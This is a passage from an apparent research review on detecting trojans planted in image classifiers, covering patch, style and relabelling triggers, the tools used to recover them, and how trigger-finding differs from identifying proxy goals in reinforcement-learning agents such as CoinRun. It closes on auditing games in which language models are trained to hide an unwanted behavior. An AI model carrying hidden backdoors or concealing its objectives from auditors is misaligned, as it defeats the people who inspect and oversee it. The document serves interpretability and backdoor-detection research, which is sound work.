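| Type | Triggers and target classes | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Smiley emoji (bullfrog), clownfish (albatross), green star (orangutan), strawberry (goose) | 92–98% |
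| Style | Jaguar (vizsla, a dog breed), elephant skin (ice cream), jellybeans (ruler), wood grain (capuchin) | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork (cicada), apple (bucket), sandwich (cellphone), donut (spoonbill) | 31–43% |

For the patch trojans, the researchers pasted a small picture into 1 in every 3,000 training photographs. They varied its position and colors and blurred its edges, because otherwise the network might have learned to react to any sharp-edged square. For the style trojans, an algorithm redrew whole photographs with the colors and textures of another image, such as a heap of jellybeans.

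The researchers made the natural-object trojans without altering any photographs. They used an object detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and changed the labels. They think these may be the most realistic of the trojans, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. These trojans were also the weakest, and a fork led to the answer "cicada" only 31% of the time.

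Half of the patch and style trojans affected images of only one class. The green star, for instance, made the model label wallets as orangutans but had no such effect on other objects. The researchers gave the tools being tested the target class of every trojan and, for these single-class trojans, photographs of the affected class.

### Saliency tools

Many interpretability tools start from a particular image. A saliency tool, for example, scores each pixel in a photograph by how much it contributed to the network's answer. Such a tool can't reveal a trigger that appears in none of the user's photographs. Casper and colleagues therefore tested 16 of these tools on photographs that already had a trigger patch pasted in, so the tools only had to highlight the patch.

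The researchers measured the correlation across pixels between each tool's scores and a map of the patch's true position. A perfect match gives 1, and unrelated scores give about 0. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which marks sudden changes of brightness in a photograph and doesn't use the network.

Casper and colleagues tested the tools on 100 photographs and two networks, and most struggled to beat the edge detector. Five tools did modestly better on average, and only one, occlusion, beat it consistently. Occlusion covers one part of the photograph at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. If the answer "bullfrog" disappears when the smiley is covered, the smiley probably caused it. Occlusion's known weaknesses include detecting features that are very small, very large or spread over several places.

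As with the overlap score in the 2022 challenge, a tool loses points if it highlights only the part of the patch that the network reacts to. This makes it harder to say exactly how bad the tools are, but doing worse than an edge detector is still a poor result.

### Generating an image of the trigger

Feature synthesis tools can start their search from a target class alone, such as "cicada", without a photograph that contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine of these tools, seven from earlier work and two new ones. The tools differ mainly in the kinds of image they can produce.

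**Feature visualization** adjusts an image to make one neuron as active as possible. If the neuron is the network's output for "cicada", the search looks for

x* = the image x that maximizes z(x)

where z(x) is the network's score for "cicada". If the search can change every pixel freely, it tends to end in patterns that excite the network but look like noise to people. The researchers tested two ways of preventing this. The Fourier version builds the image out of waves. The CPPN version uses a small extra network that computes each pixel's color from its position, which favors smooth shapes.

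**Adversarial patches** cover only part of a photograph. The search looks for the patch p that maximizes

average of log P(cicada | photograph with p pasted in)

over many photographs, positions and distortions, with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. The averaging is important because a patch optimized for one position in one photograph may exploit some accident of that photograph. This is close to trigger inversion, and another of the nine tools, TABOR, is an extension of Neural Cleanse with extra penalties on the size and shape of the recovered trigger.

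**Robust feature-level adversaries** (RFLA) are also patches, but they come from an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic picture. RFLA-Perturb changes the generator's internal activations until the picture it draws fools the classifier. The patches consist of shapes and textures the generator can draw, so people are more likely to recognize something in them. RFLA-Gen, one of the new tools, retrains the generator itself so that it can quickly produce many different patches.

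**SNAFUE**, the other new tool, finds real photographs that affect the network as the synthetic patches do. (The name stands for "search for natural adversarial features using embeddings".) It works in five steps:

1. Make 10 synthetic patches for the target class with the RFLA method.
2. Run these patches and 265,457 real image patches through the suspect network, and record the activations in the layer just before the output.
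3. Compare the two sets of activations by cosine similarity, u · v / (|u| |v|), which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and 0 when they have nothing in common.
4. Keep the 300 real patches most similar to a synthetic one, leaving out any that the network thinks might show the target class itself.
5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs and keep the 10 that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

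A person then looks at the ten real patches and decides what they have in common. SNAFUE can find only patches that are in its collection. Even when the researchers added the four actual trigger patches to the collection, SNAFUE's top ten included the right one in only two of the four cases.

### What participants recognized

Each tool produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the tool's objective. They showed these to participants and asked which of eight options the images resembled. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in color or meaning. A thousand people took part, in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a different tool, and the tenth saw images from all nine.

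The table gives the share of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Tool | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualization, Fourier, inner neurons | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, Fourier, output neuron | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualization, CPPN, inner neurons | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
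| Feature visualization, CPPN, output neuron | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| RFLA-Gen | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Even with the target class known and the right answer on a list of eight, people using the best single tool, RFLA-Perturb, identified the trigger 47% of the time on average. People shown the images from all nine tools averaged 49%, which is not a statistically significant difference.

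Recognition rates varied widely between the trojans behind these averages. With RFLA-Perturb, 99% of participants recognized the sandwich and 98% the fork, but only 10% recognized the strawberry. For every patch and natural-object trojan, at least one tool allowed 69% or more of participants to recognize the trigger. If someone had known in advance which tool would work best for each of those eight trojans, the average would have been 89%.

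Nobody inspecting a suspect network would know that. The group that saw images from all nine tools averaged about 70% on the same eight trojans, because the misleading images were mixed with the good ones. Of the people who saw only RFLA-Gen's images, 69% chose the strawberry, compared with 35% of those who also saw the other tools' images. Casper and colleagues recommend using several tools together. That seems sensible because no tool worked on every trojan, but users must then decide which images to believe.

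With the best tools, people recognized natural-object triggers most often, even though these worked less than half the time. No tool reliably helped people recognize the style triggers, which worked 82% to 100% of the time. The tools' assumptions probably explain much of this difference. RFLA and SNAFUE produce patches that look like objects, which suits a fork or a donut, but a style has no particular shape. The question format may also have contributed, since the answer options were words for natural objects and images for the other two types.

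Some of the scores are also hard to interpret because participants had to choose an answer from a list. TABOR got 45% on the jellybeans trojan, although its images looked mostly like random noise. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise resembled the correct option more than it resembled the others. The same effect can also push scores below chance. None of the participants who saw the CPPN images for the output neuron chose elephant skin or wood grain, whereas random guessing would have produced about a dozen correct answers for each. Without a list, a person might not have been able to name the trigger from TABOR's noise.

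The researchers also tried to replace the participants with CLIP, a network trained to match images with descriptions. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer did not exceed 21% for any tool.

### Why inner neurons were less helpful

One might expect the neurons inside a network to reveal more about a trojan than its output does. In this test they revealed less. With the CPPN version of feature visualization, people recognized 37% of triggers from images of the output neuron and 24% from images of inner neurons. (With the Fourier version, both were at chance, so there was nothing to compare.)

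The researchers chose which inner neurons to visualize by running ordinary photographs through the network and doubling the activation of one neuron at a time in the layer before the output. They picked the ten neurons whose doubling raised the target class's score the most.

Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons for the poor results. A network generally recognizes a feature through a pattern of activity across several neurons, and looking at many neurons separately brings in features that have little to do with the trigger. Suppose the network detects forks through moderate activity in 30 neurons, each of which also responds to railings, combs or insect legs. Visualizing ten of these neurons separately will produce a jumble of railings, combs and legs. The output neuron adds up the contributions of all 30, so an image that strongly activates it is more likely to look like a fork.

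The method of selecting neurons may have worsened the results. Doubling an activation of zero leaves it at zero, so if a neuron is active mainly when the trigger is present, doubling its activation would have little effect on ordinary photographs, and the neuron could miss the top ten. The result is evidence against visualizing individual neurons chosen this way, but weaker evidence about methods that look for patterns across many neurons.

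### From ten images to a name

SNAFUE was also used on a smaller classifier with no planted trojans, which shows what naming involves when nobody has prepared a list of options. For example, a picture of a cat could make the network mistake a photocopier for a printer, and pictures of young children could make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. In both cases, a person could easily see what the ten images had in common.

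In other cases it was hard to tell which feature caused the mistake. One set of images made the network mistake a redbone for a vizsla (both are reddish-brown dogs). Several of the images showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and looking at them wasn't enough to tell which of these mattered. Finding out would require more experiments, such as pasting in grass without an animal.

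The researchers also tried to automate the naming by having an image-captioning network describe each of the ten images and ChatGPT summarize the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. When the common feature was a quality, such as being black and white, the summary included the objects but missed some of what they shared. People were clearly better at this step.

### The 2024 competition and its secret triggers

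The SaTML competition ran from September 2023 to March 2024 and used the same ResNet-50. In the main challenge, contestants submitted ten images or captions for each of the 12 known trojans. The organizers again surveyed 100 people, and the score to beat was 49%. A team from UNIST, a university in South Korea, set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen. FEUD came second, TextCAVs third and Prototype Generation fourth, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the organizers' results page.

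Contestants could identify the four secret triggers, all of them natural objects, "by any means necessary", with one guess for each. Casper and colleagues published the guesses in their report on the competition:

| Method | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | 4 |
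| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot | 4 |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant | 3 |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves | 1 |

Each column heading gives the target class, with the trigger in parentheses. The organizers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so they judged answers by meaning, unlike in the 2023 text challenge.

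This is the best result on naming triggers in any of these competitions. There are thousands of everyday objects, so nobody could plausibly get four right by luck. The triggers were also weak, and a chair produced the answer "coho salmon" only 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entries named the chair.

Two of SNAFUE's wrong guesses suggest that images can reflect real associations in a classifier and still miss the trojan. Boxing gloves are a natural thing to see near a punching bag, and a barrel looks something like a drum, so the network probably learned both associations from ordinary training. SNAFUE tries to leave out images that resemble the target class, but related objects can get through. In the 2023 test, people who saw SNAFUE's images picked the right natural object from a list 77% of the time. Naming the object without a list appears considerably harder, though four guesses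 from one entrant are too few to measure the difference.

### What contestants already knew

Contestants knew the four target classes. They also knew that each secret trigger was a natural object and that it worked on photographs of any class. For the lawn mower trojan, they only had to fill in the blank in "if the photograph contains a ___, the network may label it 'lawn mower'."

Contestants could also practice on the 12 known trojans in the same network, four of which were the same type as the secret ones. A contestant whose method produced an unrecognizable fork could adjust the settings until the fork became clear, then run the method on the secret targets. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar network would have no solved examples like these.

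Both methods that named all four triggers used a clean classifier for comparison. This was reasonable here because ImageNet networks are easy to download, but expecting to have a clean classifier is less realistic for a network trained on private data.

### TextCAVs, step by step

TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson of the University of Oxford, is the only one of these methods that produces words directly, rather than an image for someone to interpret. It starts with a long list of words and measures how strongly each one pushes the network toward the target class (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, *TextCAVs*, 2024).

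The method relies on CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so the phrase "a spoon" and a photograph of a spoon get similar embeddings. The suspect classifier does not represent text this way, so the first step is to map CLIP's embeddings to the classifier's activations.

To do this, Nicolson and colleagues run ordinary photographs through both networks. They then train a linear layer h that predicts the classifier's activations from CLIP's embedding of the same photograph, and another, g, that translates in the opposite direction. If C is CLIP's embedding of an image and A is the classifier's activations for it, the main training objective is to minimize

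|h(C) − A|² + |g(A) − C|²

This works only for images, because the classifier can't process text, so the researchers add a check that also works for text. Translating the embedding of "a spoon" with h and then back with g should give approximately the original embedding.

After training, they can turn any word c into a direction in the classifier's activation space:

v_c = h(CLIP's embedding of c)

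They then measure how much the score for a class k rises when the activations move slightly in that direction. The general formula uses the gradient of the score. In the layer just before the output it becomes very simple, because the class score is just a weighted sum of the activations. If w_k is the list of weights for class k, the sensitivity is

S = w_k · v_c

So once h is trained, testing a new word takes almost no computation and no photographs.

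The words a class is most sensitive to usually describe the class itself. When Nicolson and colleagues ran TextCAVs on a standard ImageNet network, the top words for "bullfrog" included "green frog", "toad" and "snapping turtle". In a trojaned network, ordinary associations like these could easily outrank the trigger. For the competition, Nicolson therefore also measured sensitivity to each word in a clean ImageNet classifier and ranked the words by the difference between the two networks.

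A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the classifier has only three activations before the output. The trojaned network's weights for "lawn mower" are (2, −1, 0.5) and the clean network's are (0.3, −1, 0.5). For simplicity, assume that each word has the same direction in both networks, with (0.1, −2, 1) for "grass" and (1, 0.2, 0.4) for "spoon".

| Word | Trojaned network | Clean network | Difference |
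|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2.70 | 2.53 | 0.17 |
| Spoon | 2.00 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

In the trojaned network alone, "grass" ranks above "spoon". But the clean network also associates grass with lawn mowers, so subtracting the clean network's scores removes most of the score for "grass" and leaves most of the score for "spoon".

Nicolson got the list of words by asking a language model for terms related to each ImageNet class. A trigger can't appear in the results unless the language model or a user thinks of the right word, but users can test new words immediately. This makes the method much more flexible than the TrojAI evaluators' test for shortcuts, which needed photographs with labels for every feature.

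The TextCAVs results also show that the competition's two challenges measured different skills. Nicolson used the method to name all four secret triggers, but it came only third at helping survey participants recognize the 12 known ones. Nicolson could investigate a puzzling word list further and use background knowledge to rule out words, while participants saw only a fixed set of captions.

Nicolson and colleagues later tried the method on chest X-rays. Before training a classifier, they removed from the data every patient who had a collapsed lung but no medical device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. Every remaining patient with a collapsed lung had a device, so the classifier could use the device as a shortcut. The researchers then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how strongly each one pushed the classifier toward "collapsed lung". Of the top 50, 44 mentioned a medical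 device, and only two described the condition itself.

This bias was also planted, but it resembles an accidental shortcut more than the fork trigger for "cicada" does. The comparison with a normal classifier again mattered, because even for a classifier trained on the full data, 13 of the top 50 sentences mentioned devices. A few sentences about tubes near the top of a single list would therefore be weak evidence of the bias. The ranking also contained sentences with no obvious connection to the diagnosis, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the classifier, the translation from CLIP or noise in the gradients was responsible.

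### RFLA-Gen2, FEUD and Prototype Generation

The other three new methods generated images, and each needed a way to keep the target class from obscuring the trigger. If the target is "drum", the easiest way to make the network output "drum" is to generate an image of a drum.

RFLA-Gen2 retrains an image generator to draw patches that fool the classifier, with a penalty for patches that resemble the target class. It also compares the trojaned classifier's predictions with those of a clean one. A trojan can have side effects on classes that look like the trigger. If spoons trigger the label "lawn mower", the network may also begin to confuse ladles with lawn mowers. The UNIST team looked for new confusions like this and, for natural-object trojans, checked whether the network assigned the generated patch to one of the confused classes. UNIST credits the team's win to careful tuning and clearer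 images. It reports that the same lab later came second in a 2026 SaTML competition on trojans in language models.

FEUD, which TrojAI's evaluators also worked on, combines images and words. It starts by generating an adversarial patch, again with a penalty for resembling the target class. A captioning tool based on CLIP describes the patch, and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) then redraws the patch more clearly, guided by the caption. The competition report describes FEUD's images as the most realistic of any entry.

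Moore and Shriver, two members of the FEUD team, published the captions for all 12 known trojans, a useful record of naming triggers without a list. The fork's caption was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". The captions for the clownfish, green star and donut were also right. Others described the smiley as a yellow object with a face, the sandwich as a hamburger, the strawberry only as "a piece of fruit", and the apple as a "blue and green object" in someone's hands.

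All four style captions were wrong. The caption for the jaguar style described a dog standing in grass. That trojan's target class is a breed of dog, so the method may have drifted toward the target despite the penalty. FEUD's last stage can also make such mistakes harder to notice, because a diffusion model given the wrong caption can turn a vague patch into a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

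Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, takes almost the opposite approach. It changes pixels directly and makes few assumptions about what the image should look like. Its developers accept that the images may be harder to recognize because they want to avoid ones that look sensible but misrepresent what the network learned. They found that maximizing only the target class's score tended to hide trojans behind stronger, ordinary features of the class. They changed the objective and added a term that rewards variety across the images, but ordinary features still dominated some of the results. The method ranked last of the four in the survey, yet its developers named three of the secret triggers. The fourth was a potted plant, and they guessed something similar, a Christmas tree.

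Casper and colleagues conclude from the two tests that, for every patch and natural-object trojan, some method could help people find the trigger. Style triggers were still hard to identify in 2024. The researchers suggest that current techniques may be unable to represent a style, or that people may be unable to recognize these particular styles even from a good image. To find out, researchers could show participants photographs that actually have the jellybean or wood-grain style and ask the same question. If most people still chose the wrong option, better techniques wouldn't help much.

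## How finding a trigger differs from identifying a proxy goal

The contestants who named the spoon had one blank to fill in a sentence whose form they already knew. Finding a trigger usually comes down to this. Given a network f, ordinary inputs x and a suspected target output y, the solver looks for a feature t such that

f(x with t) = y

for most x. The output gives the search a direction, and a candidate is easy to check, because the solver can add t to some inputs and see what the network does.

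A solver can search for a trigger by working backward from the output it causes, but a proxy goal has no single output to start from. An agent that heads for green things turns left in one maze and right in another. The agent also pursues its goal without a trigger, on ordinary inputs. These include every input from training, where the proxy and the intended goal call for the same actions.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) formally define the proxy-goal case in *CoinRun*. Let R be the reward the developers intended, R′ the proxy, and π the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. In the training environments, π is close to the best policy for R and to the best policy for R′. In some new environments these two policies differ, and π matches the one for R′. A solver therefore has to name R′. Because R′ assigns a value to every situation the agent could be in, naming it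 commits the solver to predictions about situations nobody has tried.

### The CoinRun agent

The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level, avoids obstacles and monsters, and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, according to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game.

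Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

Both "move right" and "reach the wall at the end" seemed plausible descriptions of the agent's goal. To distinguish between them, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The table compares the behavior expected under each goal with what the agent did.

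| Level | If the goal is the coin | If the goal is the end wall | If the goal is to move right | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall, as in training | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Went to the end |
| Coin in a random place | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Usually went to the end |
| End wall that lets the agent through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Keeps going | Kept going, 114 times out of 114 |

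Of the three, only "move right" fits every row, but it may not be the final answer. The character starts on the left in all these levels, so "get as far as possible from the start" fits just as well. Only a level where the character starts somewhere else could distinguish the two.

It is also hard to tell whether getting the coin is even a small part of the agent's goal. When Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent collected the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels, but a crude program that only moves or jumps to the right collected it in 55.5%. The researchers think the agent may have gained the extra 3.6 points just by dodging monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

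Langosco and colleagues also looked inside the agent, which has an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic seems the natural place to look for a goal, since it rates how good a situation is. Across 950 screens, its estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the character stood just to the left of the wall, and the character then walked through it.

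So a solver who read the goal from the critic would have answered "reach the wall" and been wrong about all 114 cases, because training had given the two parts different proxies. The researchers also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. These saliency maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but the researchers concluded that the maps alone couldn't rule out some role for the coin.

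### What a trigger search would return

Suppose a solver received this agent without any explanation and tried trigger inversion on it. The solver would first have to pick a target output.

"Press right" is a poor choice because the agent already does that on most screens, so almost any patch would appear to work. Searching for a patch that makes the agent press left might produce something that looks like a monster ahead, or just noise. Either way, the solver would learn how to make the agent retreat for a moment. The solver could instead search for a patch that raises the critic's estimate, but if that produced anything recognizable, it would probably be the end wall, and the solver would make the mistake described above.

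A picture of a coin wouldn't show whether the agent seeks coins. In training, the coin was always next to the end wall, so a network could use it as a sign that the end is near. An agent that uses the coin this way and an agent that seeks coins could both respond strongly to the same patch.

Researchers who look for trojans in agents have partly avoided the problem of choosing an output. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) treats the trigger as a sequence of moves by an adversary and searches for sequences after which the agent does badly in any way. A similar search on CoinRun that could move the coin would soon find levels in which the agent misses it. This would be valuable because it would expose the failure before anyone relied on the agent. But these levels would fit the goals "reach the wall", "move right" and "get away from the start" equally well. The search would also need the intended reward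 to measure failure, and somebody would have to think of letting it change the coin's position.

Finding out whether an agent is pursuing the coin takes a different sort of test, which starts from a proposed goal and changes the situation to see if the agent's choices follow. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies such a test to CoinRun. When the coin is placed directly in front of the standard agent, the agent still continues to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many positions doesn't continue to the end when the coin is right in front of it, and the paper concludes that this agent did intend to get the coin. The test works well, but someone must first propose the coin as a possible goal.

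### Many goals fit the same behavior

Research on inverse reinforcement learning addresses the difficulty of naming a goal from behavior. Reinforcement learning uses a given reward to produce behavior, and the inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain behavior already observed.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) includes an example that is simplified here. Two agents move through a maze with two marked squares, x and y, and reaching either square ends the game. Agent A gets a reward of 10 at x and nothing at y. Agent B gets 10 at x and 3 at y. For both agents, each step taken to reach a reward reduces its value by a fifth.

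Suppose x is five steps away and y is four. For B, x is worth 10 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3 and y is worth 3 × 0.8⁴ = 1.2, so B goes to x. A does too. An observer could not tell them apart in this maze, however long they watched. If added walls put x 11 steps away and leave y at four, x is worth 10 × 0.8¹¹ = 0.9 to B, less than y's 1.2, so B goes to y while A still goes to x.

More observations of the same kind do not help here. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that if two reward functions lead to exactly the same behavior, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Watching the CoinRun agent play another million ordinary levels would provide no further evidence of whether it sought the coin.

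Observing an agent in new environments can help identify its rewards. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange an environment at will needs few experiments to do this, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. They also simulated a more realistic experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 maze. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misestimated the reward of at least one square by more than 5, on a scale where the largest reward was 10. Observing the agent in more mazes, chosen to rule out as many explanations as possible, allowed better estimates.

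Some ambiguity remains in every environment, but much of it is harmless. Doubling all of B's rewards changes nothing about what B does, so nobody needs to know which version is correct. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) formalizes this by grouping reward functions that a given kind of data can't distinguish. Whether the ambiguity matters depends on how the agent will be used. An operator can ignore the difference between "coin" and "right" if they will only run the CoinRun agent on standard levels, but not if they plan to move the coins.

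Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found a worse kind of ambiguity. The calculation for A and B assumed that both agents choose the best route to what they value. Without that assumption, behavior depends on two unknowns, the reward R and a planner p that turns rewards into actions:

p(R) = π

For any behavior π and any reward R, some planner makes this equation true. The CoinRun agent might value the right side and plan well. It might value the left side and always choose the worst available action. Or it might value nothing and have a planner that presses "right" regardless. All three descriptions predict the same behavior in every possible level, so testing the agent on new levels can't distinguish them.

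Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation fails, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. Given a program that reproduces the agent's behavior, it takes hardly any extra code to declare that the agent values whatever it does, or to flip the signs of both the planner and the reward. They conclude that an observer has to bring in assumptions about what counts as a sensible goal or planner, since these can't be inferred from behavior.

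This result matters less than it seems to for predicting what an unchanged agent will do, because descriptions that agree about every possible situation predict its behavior equally well. It matters when somebody changes the agent, since an agent that valued the left side but planned backward would go right, and would start going left if developers improved its planning.

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about inferring human preferences from behavior alone. A solver with access to a network's internals has more evidence, and might find one part that plans and another that stores the plan's goal. But they still have to decide which internal quantity counts as the goal, and in CoinRun the obvious candidate, the critic's estimate, gave the wrong answer.

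### Are planted triggers the easier case?

If goals are this ambiguous, poor results on trojans suggest that reading goals from a model's internals will also be hard. Casper and colleagues say of their own benchmark that planting a trojan tends to create a strong association between trigger and response, so finding one "may be a much easier challenge than real-world debugging".

They cite Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, who define strength through training data. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on images that contain some feature, after training on k examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

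s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the result. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed. One more photograph with grass in it makes hardly any difference. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that a trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Their reasoning is that a successful attack takes a model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it with only a small number of examples, so each example must have had a large effect somewhere along the way.

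They checked this in eight settings with small photographs, training 100,000 models in each. A measure based on feature strength separated poisoned training images from clean ones with an AUROC of 97% or more in seven settings. In the eighth, the AUROC was only 61%, because the training sets contained so many poisoned images that adding more had no effect. With smaller training sets, it rose to 99%.

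This is decent evidence that ordinary planted triggers are strong, but weaker evidence that they are easy to find in a finished network, since the method needs the training data and a huge number of extra models. In the photograph benchmark, people recognized the weak fork trigger far more often than the much stronger style triggers, which is evidence against a simple link between how strong a trigger is and how easy it is to find.

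Triggers also aren't always separate from the features a network learns from ordinary data. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats, left the labels correct, and trained a model that tended to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. They note that a tennis ball has a similar effect on ImageNet models that no one has attacked. They argue that without some assumption about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature.

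Triggers may sometimes be the harder case, because an attacker can choose anything as a trigger and has an incentive to choose something testers won't come across. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) considers triggers made of conditions that are normal in an agent's environment but almost never occur together, which leaves the defender with no idea what to look for. In theory, an attacker can even plant a trojan that leaves no statistical trace. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves this for networks with a particular kind of random first layer.

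No attacker plants a proxy goal. It affects the agent's behavior continually, and a person could often guess it. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that offer more frequent feedback, and their other experiments fit this. In one, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Someone watching the agent would soon suggest that it collects keys.

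Evidence from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, points the same way. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, some of them in two stages with different objects, and then offered each agent pairs of objects it had not trained on together. The choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and modeled the chance of choosing object A over object B as

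1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

so that a lead of one point means A wins 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the rest. Shape generally mattered more than color, and preferences from the first stage survived the second.

These mazes were small and had only a handful of colors and shapes, so it isn't surprising that the goals were simple. The results also suggest that "the agent seeks red crosses" would be incomplete even when true, because the agent has preferences of varying strength among objects it has never encountered.

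A simple goal is also easy to misname. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for color over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examined many such agents and traced some agents' apparent preference for shape to the color channel they happened to use to detect their target. Screens make yellow from red and green light. An agent that looks for lines in the red channel would detect a red line much as it detected the yellow one, while an agent that relies on the green channel would hardly detect it. "Prefers lines" and "prefers yellow" would both be wrong, although each describes what some of the agents did in that test.

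A proxy goal produces visible behavior in everyday situations, but that behavior is also exactly what the developers wanted, so it doesn't reveal the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. To expose the proxy, somebody has to vary a feature that training held fixed. In CoinRun, the coin's position was an obvious feature to change because the standard levels always put it at the far right. In a richer environment, it is harder to know what to vary because nobody has a list of all the features that happened to coincide during training.

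A trigger can be far harder to find than a proxy goal, but it is much easier to confirm. The trigger may be one meaningless string among 10^67, whereas a goal may be as simple as "collect keys". A solver who tries the right string sees the target output at once, but a solver who suspects that the goal is "move right" has to keep inventing levels where that goal would lead to different behavior than the other candidates would. Success at finding triggers is therefore weak evidence that a method could identify goals, and failure is also weak evidence about goals if the method failed because the string was arbitrary.

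### The cases in between

Some of the trojans already described have features of both problems. The fork that produces "cicada" has a fixed target output, but the trigger is an everyday concept, as many proxy goals are. Natural trojans such as the tennis ball are even closer to proxy goals, since nobody planted them and there is no record of the right answer. But they lack the feature that makes goals difficult to identify, because each one pushes toward a single label and a solver can test it with a pasted picture.

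TrojAI's game-playing agents come close from the other side. Their planted goals guided them only when a trigger was present.

Reference models are only partly useful for identifying goals. Subtracting a clean classifier's associations helped reveal the spoon because clean classifiers were available. For CoinRun, the equivalent would be an agent trained with coins in different places. Such an agent is easy to train. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. But developers who know to vary the coin's position already know most of the answer, and would do better to train the agent that way from the start.

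Another approach is to generate several candidate goals and look for a situation that distinguishes them. Armstrong and colleagues did this with a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. It used the rewards in training levels and unlabeled screens from new levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right side and one for getting the coin. A person who saw a typical high-scoring image for each could choose the intended function, and that choice takes only one bit of information. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. The algorithm gave the agent a better goal and didn't identify the one it already had, but a solver could use the same step to decide what to test next.

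In the 2023 text challenge, strings that produced the target output usually had nothing to do with the planted triggers. This problem is even more serious for goals, where a proposed goal may explain all the observed behavior and still be wrong. Organizers can compare a proposed trigger with the text they planted, but they should judge a proposed goal by its predictions in situations the solver hasn't seen. On ordinary CoinRun levels, "reach the wall" and "move right" would both predict the agent's behavior correctly. On the levels with a permeable wall, "move right" would predict all 114 cases correctly, while "reach the wall" would predict none of them.

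## Tests in which solvers are not told what behavior to look for

Most trojan competitions gave solvers a good idea of what to look for, such as a target label or a list of target texts. Solvers know less in an auditing game. One group of researchers trains a language model to behave in an unwanted way, and usually also to hide the behavior. A second group, the auditors, then has to work out what the behavior is. Most of these models have no trigger, so the behavior can appear in ordinary conversations, as a proxy goal would.

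### The 2025 hidden-objective audit

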